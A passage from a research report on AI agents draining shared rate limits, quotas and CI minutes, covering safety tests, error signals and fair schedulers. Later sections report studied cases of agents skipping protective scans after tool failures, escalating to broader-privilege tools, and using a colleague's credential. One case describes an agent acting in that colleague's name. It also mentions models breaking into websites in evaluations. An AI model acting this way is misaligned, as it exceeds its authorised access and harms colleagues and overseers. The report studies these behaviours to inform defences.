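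The games also make everyone who depends on the resource a player. GovSim tells the models how much fish is left and has them discuss their catches, and they all lose if the stock collapses. In contrast, a colleague whose deployment fails because an agent used up the CI minutes has no part in the agent's task, and the agent may finish before the colleague notices. To imitate that situation, a fishery game would need villagers who depend on the fish but take no part in the conversation, and whose losses don't affect the models' score.

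### What do existing safety tests count?

Before releasing a model, developers run some tests for harm to shared systems. For Mythos 5, Anthropic took real internal coding sessions in which Claude models had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database. It cut each session off just before the destructive action and let different models continue for up to eight actions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, simulated most of the computer's responses and then scored the behaviour from 0 to 10 on several scales.

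Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, and more likely than Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to have wider effects, such as changing a shared database instead of local code. Anthropic flagged only 1–2% of sessions, even though it chose starting points that had already led to trouble.

Impact scope, the scale for how much an action affects, comes closest to measuring harm to other users. But Anthropic calculates it only for runs with at least one destructive action. An agent that reads test results every five seconds doesn't delete or change anything, so a run in which it used up the whole team's API limit might receive no impact score.

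The eight-action cut-off suits this test, since the first destructive command came after the eighth action in fewer than 2% of preliminary runs. Exhausting a limit often takes longer. The eight subagents in the earlier polling example took 52 minutes and 5,000 requests to do it. An agent can start such a loop with one command, but the test would end before the loop used up the limit. The simulated computer is also a problem, because a simulated service enforces a limit only if the model simulating it tracks usage and refuses requests.

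METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from real use and from tests that weren't designed to provoke misbehaviour. The June 2026 version contains 44 incidents, which METR scores on deception and on overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task. Both scores depend on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent, which helps in judging whether an agent might escape control. They don't depend on how many people the agent harmed. An agent that exhausts a CI quota while repairing tests as asked hasn't clearly acted against its user's intention, so the catalogue wouldn't include its case even if it locked out many colleagues.

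The catalogue also can't show how common any behaviour is. Of the 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, 18 from METR's own evaluations and three from OpenAI, while companies shared the other two anonymously. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 assesses much larger harms. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report's section on misalignment covers catastrophic harm that a model causes on purpose, and excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic rates the risk of such deliberate catastrophes as low. Mowshowitz mostly accepts that rating, but argues that Anthropic should also consider incidental harm, which a model causes while pursuing something else. An agent causes a minor harm of this kind when it uses up a shared limit and a colleague's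 request is refused, and the low rating for deliberate catastrophe does not measure how often this happens.

Mowshowitz also questions whether Anthropic would notice bad behaviour in its records. In 141,006 evaluation runs, its models had unintended access to the open internet, and in three cases they broke into real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review it began after events at OpenAI. Heavy use of a shared limit would be harder to spot than a break-in, because each request is permitted.

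Studies of attacks that waste resources usually focus on harm to the agent's owner rather than to other users who share a limit. Shapira and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which planted instructions drove agents into endless loops with a success rate of over 80%, which measures how reliably an attacker can trap an agent. Their own relay test measured tokens, which the agents' owner pays for. Neither number measures whether another user was refused. The amount of waste is an unreliable guide to this harm, which depends on how scarce capacity is at the time.

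The following table compares these tests and records.

| Test or record | What it counts | Does it show other users' loss of access? |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive-action test by Anthropic | Scores for up to eight actions in a simulated computer | Only if the judge considers an action destructive |
| Job queue experiment by Anthropic | Total requests sent and jobs accepted | Only in total, with no figures for each agent |
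| Conflict over one server, also by Anthropic | How the conflict ended and how long it took | Lockouts of other agents, but not of people |
| Loop and email tests by Shapira and colleagues | Tokens, running processes and a failed email server | The owner's loss, in one case |
| Incident catalogue by METR | Overreach and deception | Not scored |
| GovSim | Whether the shared resource survives | Only for the models that take part |

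### What would a test of harm to others have to record?

A suitable test needs other users who draw on the same limit. These could be simple scripts that send requests at a known pace, with a real rate limiter that refuses any requests over the limit. The researchers would record each request's time and sender, and whether the service accepted it. For delayed or refused requests, they would also record what the sender missed as a result, because a count of refusals doesn't distinguish a failed status check from a failed emergency repair.

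They would also have to run the scripts without the agent. In the earlier example, ten colleagues needed 30 requests a minute from a limit of 100, and the fast agent caused 200 refusals. If the colleagues had needed 110 a minute, the service would have refused ten a minute even with no agent present. The harm due to the agent is the difference between the two runs, or

*H* = Σ *v*ⱼ × (*F*ⱼ with the agent − *F*ⱼ without it)

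where *F*ⱼ is the number of times user *j* was refused and *v*ⱼ is what each refusal cost that user. A value of 1 for every *v*ⱼ gives a plain count, which is easier to agree on but treats all refusals alike.

Both runs must cover the same period, which must continue after the agent reports success. Otherwise a fast agent benefits from a shorter observation, and the test misses any background process it leaves running. For an hourly limit, the period should include at least one reset. A monthly quota is harder to test in real time, but researchers can shrink it, for example to 300 CI minutes that renew after three days.

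A low *H* isn't enough to show that an agent is considerate, because an agent also harms nobody if it gives up at the first refusal, or if it sends one request a minute all night while the rest of the limit goes unused. The test therefore needs to record whether the agent finished, how long it took and how much capacity went unused. It should also include a quiet period, in which a good agent would speed up, and a busy one, in which it would slow down. Researchers should note what each agent could see of the limit and of the other users. Otherwise they can't tell an agent that ignored the other users from one that had no way of knowing about them.

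Showing that harm is rare takes many runs. When *n* independent runs produce no harmful case, researchers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A series of 120 runs, as in the server conflict, could at best show a rate below 2.5%. Showing a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs with no harmful case. But a test that always places agents under a tight shared limit doesn't need to show a rate that low, because it measures how agents behave in that situation. Monitoring real use can then show how often the situation arises.

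Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Mythos 5 to tell real usage data from artificial copies, and the model picked correctly in 84% of pairs, according to results Anthropic published. A scripted colleague who sends exactly three requests every minute might well make a model suspect a test. Replaying a real team's request records would look more natural, and would show which of that team's requests an agent would have displaced.

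## Can an agent tell from documentation and error messages that a limit is shared?

An agent can't deliberately leave capacity for colleagues unless it can tell that they share its limit. Before a task, it can read the provider's documentation, which usually states the scope of each limit. During the task, it can read the headers (short fields that a server attaches to its responses) and the error codes returned when a request is refused. A careful agent can often work out from these sources that a limit is shared, but rarely who shares it or how much they need.

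### What an error code reveals

A 429 response from OpenAI can have five causes, and only one of them goes away by itself within a short time.

| Error | What has run out | What restores access |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit reached | Requests or tokens for a short period | Waiting, then retrying |
| `credit_balance_exhausted` | The organisation's prepaid credit | Someone buys more credit |
| `organization_usage_limit_exceeded` | The usage limit that OpenAI sets for the organisation | OpenAI approves a higher limit |
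| `organization_spend_limit_exceeded` | The organisation's spending limit | An administrator raises the limit, or a new month begins |
| `project_spend_limit_exceeded` | The project's spending limit | An administrator raises the limit, or a new month begins |

Retrying helps only with the first error. With the others, retries fail until someone restores access or a set date arrives. A program that checks only for status code 429 treats all five errors the same way. Even when the limit is temporary, an agent that keeps resending a request can prolong the shortage for everyone who shares the limit, because OpenAI counts failed requests towards the limit per minute.

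Three of the codes contain the word "organization" or "project". An agent that receives one of them can infer that other people have probably lost access too, and that the useful next step is to tell someone.

Atlassian's *Rate limiting* describes a similar system for Jira, a program that companies use to track tasks and faults as "tickets". When Jira refuses a request, its response includes one of four reasons. One means that a single ticket has been changed too often, and the agent can continue with other tickets. Another means that one endpoint (an address for one type of request) has received too many requests per second, and other endpoints still work. The remaining two mean that an hourly quota has run out, and Atlassian tells developers to pause all requests until it resets. One of these two, `jira-quota-global-based`, refers to a quota that every company using the same app shares,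 but an agent would have to look up what "global" means here.

### Headers and the IETF draft

Many services also send headers that report how much capacity is left and when it returns. Providers name and define these headers differently, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on a common format. Another header, Retry-After, gives the time to wait after a refusal.

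Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose two headers for describing rate limits. RateLimit-Policy describes the rule, such as 100 requests in 60 seconds. RateLimit gives the amount left and the number of seconds it has to last. Either can include a partition key, a string that identifies the allowance a request draws on. A refusal can also list the rules the caller has exceeded.

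The format is not yet a standard. In *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, Pardue found the technical design sound but rated version 10 "Not Ready", mainly because of many small problems. Version 11 followed on 23 May 2026, expiring on 24 November. IETF drafts are valid for at most six months, so the authors must keep publishing new versions until the IETF adopts the format as a standard or drops it.

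Even if every service adopted the draft, an agent could follow it and still use up a quota that other agents share. The draft says that a caller should not exceed the available amount, but it explicitly allows a caller to use all of it and then wait. It also warns that even when the available amount is positive, the server may refuse the next request, for instance because another caller has already used what remained.

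### What the signals leave out

A header that shows 30 requests remaining looks the same whether the agent is the only caller or ten others are about to start work. None of these headers lists the other callers, how urgent their work is or what they will need next. The server usually has no information about urgency or future needs. Its operator may also have good reason not to reveal who the other callers are, since Polli and colleagues warn that callers could use quota information to learn about another user's traffic or to overload the service.

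The partition key gives an agent a little evidence about whether a limit is shared. If two responses carry the same key, the requests drew on the same allowance, and a rule named "peruser" suggests that the allowance belongs to one person. But the key can be an arbitrary code, and the draft advises servers to keep sensitive information out of it.

Error messages can also mislead. In *429 errors while the agent is going through the tasks*, a March 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, a user posted the full error that had interrupted an agent. It included the model's name, a delay of about one second and the sentence "You have exhausted your capacity on this model." It did not specify whose capacity that was, and on Google's Gemini API "your quota" can mean a whole project's quota.

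Some limits don't appear in anything the agent can read. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that model providers offer, notes that OpenAI shows some limits for batch jobs only on a dashboard. An agent without access to that page would have to ask a person.

### When a wrapper hides the headers

Agents often reach a service through a wrapper, a program that turns the service's API into tools for a model. Many wrappers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such tools. If the wrapper discards the headers, the model never receives them.

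Dawson (2026), in *Atlassian MCP Server Rate Limits*, describes listing 30 tickets through Atlassian's own MCP server and then being unable to run another query for at least half an hour. The error gave neither the waiting time nor the amount used. Another user with the same problem wrote that the language models were "just guessing" how long to wait.

Sometimes the service omits the information. In April 2026, some apps received more 429 responses from Jira, and these had no Retry-After header, according to Atlassian's *Some Forge apps experiencing increased Jira API rate limiting errors (429)* (2026). The same month, a developer reported in *2026 point-based rate limits* that one response contained two waiting times, 89 seconds and 3,141 seconds. An agent that had read the documentation could have chosen between them, because the longer time was in a test header that Atlassian did not yet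 enforce. But the response also contained a reason code that the documentation didn't list.

A framework can hide a rate-limit error from the agent by retrying the request automatically. The test program in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) retries up to eight times after a 429 response. If a retry succeeds, the model receives no sign that capacity is short, and it may start more subagents.

### A bulk search in a company's ticket system

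Suppose a developer asks an agent to find every complaint about slow loading among a company's 6,000 Jira tickets. The agent has never used Jira, so it reads Atlassian's documentation. It should first check what kind of credential it has, since Atlassian applies different limits to different kinds of credentials.

| Credential | Main limit | Who shares it | When capacity returns |
|---|---|---|---|
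| A person's API token | Requests per second to each endpoint | Everyone in the company whose programs use that endpoint | Every second |
| An app in the default tier | 65,000 points an hour | Every company that uses the app | At the next full hour |
| An app with a separate quota for each company | 65,000 to 500,000 points an hour | Everyone in the company who uses the app | At the next full hour |

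The per-second limits also apply to the apps. Calls through the MCP server can also use AI credits from a pool that belongs to the whole organisation, according to Atlassian's *How Rovo credits work*.

People find these scopes confusing too. In *Does anyone know if rate limiting applies to accounts or tokens?*, Bourdages (2025) could not tell from the documentation whether three tokens on one account shared an allowance. According to the version Atlassian updated in June 2026, the per-second limit applies to the whole company, so even tokens from different accounts share it.

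With a personal token, the company can read 150 single tickets per second. If the agent starts 20 subagents that each read 10 tickets a second, they send 200 requests a second. Once any reserve for short bursts is gone, Jira refuses some requests to that endpoint from any program in the company. The disruption is short, because reading 6,000 tickets at 150 a second takes 40 seconds. *Burst API Rate Limits* (Lee, 2026) describes the same risk with ordinary scripts. One employee's script for copying tickets to a spreadsheet can break a colleague's script and slow down apps the company has bought.

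An app in the default tier can do more damage, because using up its quota also blocks its requests for other companies. Jira counts 1 point per request plus 1 point for each ticket it returns, so reading the 6,000 tickets one at a time uses 12,000 points. If a page of search results holds 100 tickets, the agent needs 60 pages at 101 points each, or 6,060 points. Eight subagents that each repeat the whole search use 48,480 points, about three quarters of the hourly quota. Once the quota is used up, Jira refuses all requests from the app until the next full hour.

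The search is read-only, but one page of results uses as much of the quota as creating 101 tickets at 1 point each. Software that runs agents often lets them read data without asking a person, because reading does not change the data. A permission system that separates reading from writing therefore prevents damage to data but does not protect other users' access.

The agent then has to compare its estimate with the points remaining. Jira reports that number consistently only when less than about 20% of the quota (here, 13,000 points) is left. If a response doesn't include the number, more than 13,000 points probably remain, so a search that uses 6,060 should fit.

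Suppose a response shows 11,000 points remaining and 10 minutes until the reset. The whole search would fit, but the agent should also allow for the other users. It can estimate their consumption from the change between two responses. If the figure was 11,901 a minute earlier and the agent has used 101 points since then, the others have used 800. The amount that the agent can take is

*a* = *R* − *u* × *t*

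where *R* is the number of points remaining, *u* is the others' use per minute and *t* is the number of minutes until the reset. Here, *a* = 11,000 − 800 × 10 = 3,000 points, enough for 29 pages. The agent can fetch the other 31 pages after the reset.

This calculation assumes that the others will continue at the same pace, so it can't predict a large import that a colleague plans to start in five minutes. It also counts the agent's own subagents among the others unless they report their use to each other, as Atlassian recommends for programs that run in several parts.

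If the search doesn't fit within the quota, the agent can reduce its demand before asking for more. Fetching tickets in pages of 100 cuts requests by 99% but points by only about half, so the benefit of batching depends on whether requests or points are scarcer. Storing the results in a file that all eight subagents read avoids seven of the eight searches. Narrowing the search to recent tickets or spreading it over several hours may also be enough.

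The agent should ask a person if it can't find the limit's scope or if other people's deadlines affect the decision. That person may not know much about usage either. A request on Atlassian's issue tracker complains that company administrators can't see which app is using the quota, and an Atlassian product manager said in April 2026 that the company was building a tool for this. But a colleague will know whether a release is due that afternoon, which the agent can't learn from response headers.

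None of this is worthwhile for a very small task. A search that returns ten tickets uses 11 of 65,000 points, and an agent that stopped to ask would waste more of its colleagues' time than it saved.

### How models respond to a refusal

Experiments in 2026 show that models respond to the wording of a rate-limit error. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested five OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 24 tasks in which a tool refused one call because of a rate limit. The models had only the tools for the task and no clock. They could finish the task by repeating the call without waiting.

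| Error message | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| The tool has reached a rate limit | 5% |
| The same, followed by "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The same, followed by advice to wait a few seconds and call the named tool again | 88% |

The models were much less likely to repeat the call when it was clear that a rate limit had caused the failure. Most then ended their turn without finishing the task, which is bad for the agent's owner but convenient for anyone else who shares the limit. The models made an average of 0.37 further calls per trial when the error message read "Wait before retrying.", compared with 1.42 when it named the call to repeat.

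Xu and Wu recommend the message that names the call. In their survey of 150 widely used MCP servers, of 30 rate-limit messages that suggested a next step, 20 advised the caller to wait and retry, and none named the call. The recommendation makes sense for completing tasks, but the models in the experiment couldn't measure a wait of a few seconds. Under a real limit, an agent without a clock might repeat the call at once and be refused again. A message that named the call would be safer if the agent's software also enforced the delay.

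Where a model reads the error also affects how it responds. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. It treated a rate limit as a temporary error, for which the correct response in its tests was to repeat the same call. When the error appeared only in the tool's result, five of six mid-sized models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. In a separate test on a public benchmark, adding the error and advice as a new user message raised success after explicit errors by 10.5 to 14.2 percentage points.

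The advice for temporary errors was that retrying "is expected to succeed". This is correct for a limit that refills in a second but not for an exhausted monthly quota, so a wrapper must read the error code before adding this advice. Woo and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials.

These experiments measure whether the agent recovers, but not how its recovery affects anyone else. The same is true of *ReliabilityBench* (2026), in which rate limiting harmed agents' reliability more than any other simulated fault, though only by 2.5%.

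Research on budgets has the same gap. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a program that shows an agent after each step how many tool calls it has used and how many remain, along with the instruction "Make the best use of the available resources." That advice is reasonable for a private budget, but under a shared limit it could encourage the agent to use calls that others need.

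No published study appears to test whether a model recognises from documentation, headers or errors that other people share a limit, but two address related questions. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent sends jobs to a simulated service with limited capacity, without being told how many other clients are active. The groups used too little of the service after its capacity grew. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rate-limited API shared by many people's assistants, but it studies group behaviour rather than how agents interpret a limit's terms.

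Researchers could run a simple, direct test by giving an agent the same task and the same number of remaining requests twice, with documentation that assigns the limit to one user the first time and to a whole project the second. If the agent worked at the same pace and asked the same questions both times, it would have made no use of the difference.

### Skipped checks and borrowed credentials

A refusal can also lead an agent to take a different route to its goal. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that require a protective step, such as scanning a file before uploading it. It describes how an attacker could use up a quota that the scanner shares with another app. The upload service would still work, and the agent might upload the file without scanning it. Someone who shares the quota could cause the same failure by accident.

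The researchers tested seven models in 756 runs, deliberately making tools fail in some runs. When the protective service failed, agents went on to drop the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%), compared with 9 of 247 when failures were placed at random. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed its task, so a task success score would not have revealed the problem. The simulated faults were general service failures, and several of the models were from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may differ for current models facing a 429 response. Agents also skipped the protection in a third of the runs without any fault, so a refusal is only one of the causes.

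Agents may also respond to failure by using more powerful tools. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models three tools with limited permissions and three with broader ones, all able to complete the task. The limited tools sometimes failed temporarily. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 of 544 scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Six models used a broader tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely did.

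Another person's credential can give an agent new permissions as well as more capacity. Suppose the eight polling subagents from the earlier example use up their developer's hourly GitHub requests and then find a colleague's token in a configuration file. If they use it until the hour ends, they consume about 760 of the colleague's 5,000 requests, so the harm from the extra load may be negligible. But the colleague never authorized them to use the token, and a 429 response under the developer's allowance doesn't authorize it either. The token may let them open projects that their own developer can't, and GitHub's records attribute their actions to the colleague.

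*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested a similar temptation by continuing real coding sessions with a simulated user and simulated tools. The service rejected the agent's own credential, and a named colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs. The true tendency may be higher, because in some runs the agent never came across the file.

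In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that switching accounts might be risky, switched anyway and opened a pull request in the colleague's name. The simulated user objected that this would notify the colleague's team and asked the agent to either close the pull request or leave it alone. The agent used the colleague's account again to close it. The service had rejected the agent's credential because it was invalid, not because of a rate limit, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents borrow a credential to get more capacity.

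## Which limits and schedulers keep one agent from starving the others?

An administrator can stop an agent from using up a shared limit even if the agent has no information about the limit's other users. The simplest way is to give the agent its own credential with its own allowance. For example, a developer who runs an agent under a GitHub App installation keeps their personal token's 5,000 hourly requests for other work.

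If the provider counts all credentials together, the agent also needs a lower limit inside the organisation's limit. Anthropic allows this for workspaces and OpenAI for projects. *Usage limits*, from the French model developer Mistral, describes rate limits and an optional monthly spending cap for each workspace. When a workspace reaches its cap, Mistral rejects its requests until the next billing period or until someone raises the cap.

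Such sub-limits protect people only if the agents' caps add up to less than the organisation's total limit. Suppose an organisation has a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute and caps each of three agent workspaces at 15,000. Together the agents can still use all 40,000. If each cap is 10,000 instead, the rest of the organisation always has at least 10,000.

### Strict partitions and minimum shares

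A strict partition reserves a fixed part of the limit for each group, even when the group isn't using it. In the earlier example with a limit of 100 requests a minute, an administrator could reserve 30 for the ten colleagues and 70 for the agent. The table compares this with an open pool where the agent sends its requests first, and a pool that guarantees each side a minimum share but lends out idle capacity.

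| Situation | Requests wanted per minute | Strict partition | Open pool | Pool with minimum shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working day | People 30, agent 100 | People 30, agent 70 | People 0, agent 100 | People 30, agent 70 |
| Night | People 0, agent 100 | Agent 70, with 30 unused | Agent 100 | Agent 100 |
| Release afternoon | People 60, agent 20 | People 30, agent 20, with 50 unused | People 60, agent 20 | People 60, agent 20 |

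Over a 16-hour night, the strict partition wastes 28,800 requests that the agent could have used. On the release afternoon, it refuses 30 requests a minute from the colleagues it was meant to protect, while 50 a minute reserved for the agent go unused. The pool with minimum shares avoids both losses and still protects the colleagues during the working day.

Lending works only if the lender can get the capacity back quickly. If the agent uses all 100 requests in the first ten seconds of a minute, a colleague who arrives then must wait 50 seconds. An administrator can prevent this by always keeping ten requests free, which slows the agent by 10% at night. Job slots come back more slowly, since a CI job on GitHub can run for six hours unless someone cancels it.

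When an agent uses CI minutes from a monthly quota, the team doesn't get them back until the quota resets. A team that reserves 1,000 minutes for people therefore can't freely give them to the agent on the 2nd of the month. If people use 100 minutes a day and the reserve is still full with three days left, the team can release 700 minutes to the agent and keep 300 for people.

From the agent's side, a workspace cap at Anthropic works like the strict partition, because the capped workspace can't borrow capacity that others leave idle. To lend capacity between workspaces, an organisation needs a gateway, a program that all its calls pass through. Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* lets the gateway read the organisation's current limits, so nobody has to enter and update them by hand. A gateway can also add up use across services, which GitLab's monitoring didn't do before its customers ran into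 errors in March. But a gateway can't protect agents from traffic that bypasses it, and if it fails, everyone behind it loses access.

Organisations can also pay for separate capacity. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists reserved throughput at Azure and Google, and priority and discounted tiers at several providers. A company could run its public product on reserved capacity and its agents on the discounted tier, but it would pay for the reserved capacity even when customers weren't using it.

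### Fair queueing

Minimum shares are awkward to maintain when the number of users keeps changing. Fair queueing needs no fixed shares, because the scheduler keeps a separate queue for each user and takes one request from each in turn.

Suppose an agent has 500 requests waiting for a service that accepts 100 a minute, and a colleague then sends one. If the service handles requests in order of arrival, the colleague waits five minutes. With fair queueing, the colleague's request is first or second in line and goes through after about a second, which delays the agent's work by less than a second.

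The result depends on what counts as a user. If each subagent has its own queue, an agent with eight subagents gets eight turns for every one that a colleague gets. Lee and colleagues avoid this by giving each task an equal share, which its subagents then divide among themselves. Their setting is a provider's own machines. If *G* machines serve *N* tasks and a task has *k* agents with work outstanding, each of those agents is entitled to

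*ρ* = min(1, *G* / (*N* × *k*))

of a machine. With four machines and two tasks, one with eight busy subagents and one with a single agent, each subagent is entitled to a quarter of a machine and the single agent to a whole one. An equal division among all nine agents would give the single agent only 0.44 of a machine and the other task more than three and a half.

The Duru scheduler tracks how far each task has fallen behind its entitlement and serves the one furthest behind first. If that task's next request doesn't fit in memory, another can use the space. If a task waits too long to be admitted, Duru lets it in even if that exceeds the normal limit. In tests with three models on recorded agent workloads, Duru cut the delay of the worst-off 1% of tasks, relative to their fair share, by an average of 44.4%. Total throughput ranged from 91.8% to 127.4% of the comparison system's.

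Measuring only throughput would have hidden the unfairness that Duru addresses. Lee and colleagues also tested Continuum, a scheduler that keeps an agent's context in memory while the agent uses a tool. On one workload, it completed up to 3.5 times as much work as a scheduler that served requests in order of arrival. But as more agents shared the machines, some finished quickly because others hardly ran, and the score for the worst-off 1% rose from 3.5 to 25.5, where 1 means a fair share and higher is worse.

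*Token Latency Fairness* (September 2026) limits how much longer each token may take than it would if the customer had the machine alone. It reports that its system keeps delays down and throughput high. However, a per-token limit doesn't cover a whole agent task, in which small delays add up over hundreds of calls.

Only a provider can schedule its machines in these ways, but an organisation could apply the same turn-taking in its own gateway. The organisation would have to decide whether to allot turns by task, person or team. Under Duru's rule, a developer who starts ten separate tasks gets ten shares.

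A cap on the number of subagents is cruder and easier to set up. At the earlier polling interval of five seconds, a cap of six keeps one task within GitHub's limit of 5,000 requests an hour. Two such tasks under the same token make 8,640 requests, so the cap has to apply to all subagents using that credential, not just those in one task. The cap also doesn't limit how often each subagent calls. It can double the running time, since eight equal pieces of work take two rounds under a cap of six instead of one.

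### HiveMind, a scheduler for a shared key

On 15 April 2026, a group of researchers started 11 copies of Claude Code on one API key. Three failed after using about 45,000 tokens each, two because of connection resets and one because of a server error. The researchers concluded that the API had enough capacity and that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures, although they report no test of this. None of the failures came from a 429 response, so the incident is closer to an overload than to an exhausted limit.

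*HiveMind* is a proxy that runs on the developer's own computer. Agents send their model calls to it, and it forwards them to the provider. The agents need no changes.

HiveMind first caps how many calls can be in progress at once, with a default of five for Anthropic. This cap limits the rate only indirectly, because the rate also depends on how long each call takes. Five slots allow 30 calls a minute if each call takes ten seconds, but 100 if each takes three, which is twice the limit of 50 that HiveMind assumes for Anthropic. HiveMind therefore also counts requests and tokens over the past minute, reads the provider's headers, and pauses the agents when almost none of the quota remains.

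It then adjusts the cap as it goes, with a rule called additive increase, multiplicative decrease (AIMD). TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, has long used the same rule. If *c* is the current cap, then by default

*c* becomes min(*c*_max, *c* + 0.5) when the average response time is within its target,

*c* becomes max(*c*_min, *c* × 0.5) when responses are slower than that, or after an error such as a 429.

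The following steps start from a cap of 8 and use HiveMind's ceiling of ten calls and its two-second target for OpenAI. A new call may start while the number in progress is below the cap, *c*, so a cap of 4.5 allows five calls at once.

| Event | New value of *c* | Calls allowed at once |
|---|---|---|
| Average response takes 1.6 seconds | 8.5 | 9 |
| Average response takes 1.8 seconds | 9 | 9 |
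| The provider returns a 429 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Average response takes 1.2 seconds | 5 | 5 |
| Average response takes 2.6 seconds | 2.5 | 3 |
| Average response takes 1.4 seconds | 3 | 3 |

When the cap falls, HiveMind lets calls already in progress finish and makes new ones wait. After the last step, the cap takes 12 more good readings to return to 9, so a short spike can slow the agents for some time after the provider has recovered.

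AIMD can also bring the caps of two senders closer together, even if the senders don't communicate. Suppose two proxies under one organisation limit have caps of 8 and 2. Both caps rise by the same amount, so the gap stays at 6 until an error hits both proxies. Both caps are then halved, which narrows the gap to 3, and the next error halves it again. But the researchers haven't evaluated HiveMind on several machines. Within one proxy, all agents share a single cap, and AIMD doesn't affect whose call goes next.

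HiveMind orders tasks by priority, then by estimated token use from lowest to highest, then by age. A large task can therefore be kept waiting for as long as smaller tasks of the same priority keep arriving. For individual calls, the published design wakes one waiting request whenever a slot opens and describes no share for each agent or owner. If eight subagents and one colleague were all waiting for a slot, the design would presumably treat them as nine equal users. Duru's division by task avoids this problem.

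When a call fails, HiveMind retries it centrally, with backoff and jitter, and passes an error to the agent only if the retries run out. It also has a circuit breaker that rejects all requests for ten seconds if at least half of the last 20 failed, then lets one through as a test. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes. GitHub's engineers did something similar by hand during the outage of 17 August.

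A circuit breaker spares a struggling service from requests that would fail, but it also blocks some that would have succeeded. If it trips when half of the requests are failing, for example, it also blocks the half that were getting through. If one agent causes most of the errors, the breaker still blocks every client behind the same proxy.

### How well did HiveMind work?

The researchers tested HiveMind mainly with simulated agents and a simulated API. Each agent made a series of calls and stopped at the first error it couldn't recover from.

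| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Simulated faults | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with HiveMind | Reduction in wasted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% | None to save |
| 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% | 94% |
| 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% of calls | 73% | 18% | 48% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% of calls | 100% | 10% | 100% |
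| 10 | 60 | Slow responses | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Wasted tokens are those that agents used before they failed. Without HiveMind, agents wasted between 1,000 and 12,000 tokens per scenario, far fewer than in the April incident. Runs with HiveMind took longer because the agents waited for the limit instead of failing early.

The comparison favors HiveMind because the agents without it seem to have had no retries of their own. All ten died in a test with no simulated faults, which would be unlikely if they had retried. Real client libraries usually retry. The researchers argue that if agents retried separately, their requests would arrive together and exhaust the limit again, but they didn't test agents that used ordinary backoff with jitter.

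HiveMind's parts were switched off one at a time in the scenario with 11 agents. Seven agents died without central retries. Nine died with only the cap on simultaneous calls, so limiting concurrency alone was not nearly enough. Removing either the cap or the rate tracking made no difference, and one agent died without AIMD.

The last result is weak evidence about AIMD because it rests on a difference of one agent, and identical runs can differ by two. With everything switched on, no agent died in this test, but two of the 11 (18%) died with the same configuration in the main experiment. The evidence that retries matter is much stronger.

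The tests with real models used two servers on local machines and ten agents that made three calls each. No agent failed in the reported runs, with or without HiveMind, because these servers queue requests themselves. The tests do show that the proxy adds less than three milliseconds to a call. HiveMind remains untested against a cloud provider's hard limit, and no experiment had a colleague outside the proxy try to use the same key. The results are evidence that agents behind one proxy can run together without failing, but only indirect evidence about users outside it.

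### Budgets that the agent can't reset

Central retries still need a limit, such as a retry budget that allows no more than one retry for every ten first attempts. In the earlier example, three layers of software with four attempts each could turn 100 calls to an exhausted quota into 6,400 requests. A 10% budget, enforced by the last program before the service, would allow 110 requests.

A retry budget causes some avoidable failures. If a brief fault hits 30 of 100 calls and a second attempt would always work, a budget of 10 retries still leaves 20 calls failed. The budget also has to cover the whole group of agents and persist across restarts. Otherwise, an agent that crashes and restarts gets a fresh supply of retries.

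*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a trusted program, the host, keeps the budget and the agent can't change it. The host divides each task into fixed steps and grants tokens once for each step, when the agent reaches it. The size of the grant is based on how many tokens similar work used in normal runs. The agent gets no more tokens by restarting the step, renaming it or making a new plan.

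All model calls pass through the host's gateway, which reserves the most a call could cost before sending it. Afterwards it deducts what the call actually used and returns the rest. Suppose a task has 400,000 tokens. The host sets aside 10%, or 40,000, for recovery from failures. If it grants the first step 61,200, the other steps have 298,800 left. The gateway reserves 18,000 for the first call, which uses 7,000, and returns 11,000. The step then has 54,200 tokens, and the accounts still add up:

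400,000 = 7,000 used + 54,200 for the step + 298,800 for other steps + 40,000 for recovery.

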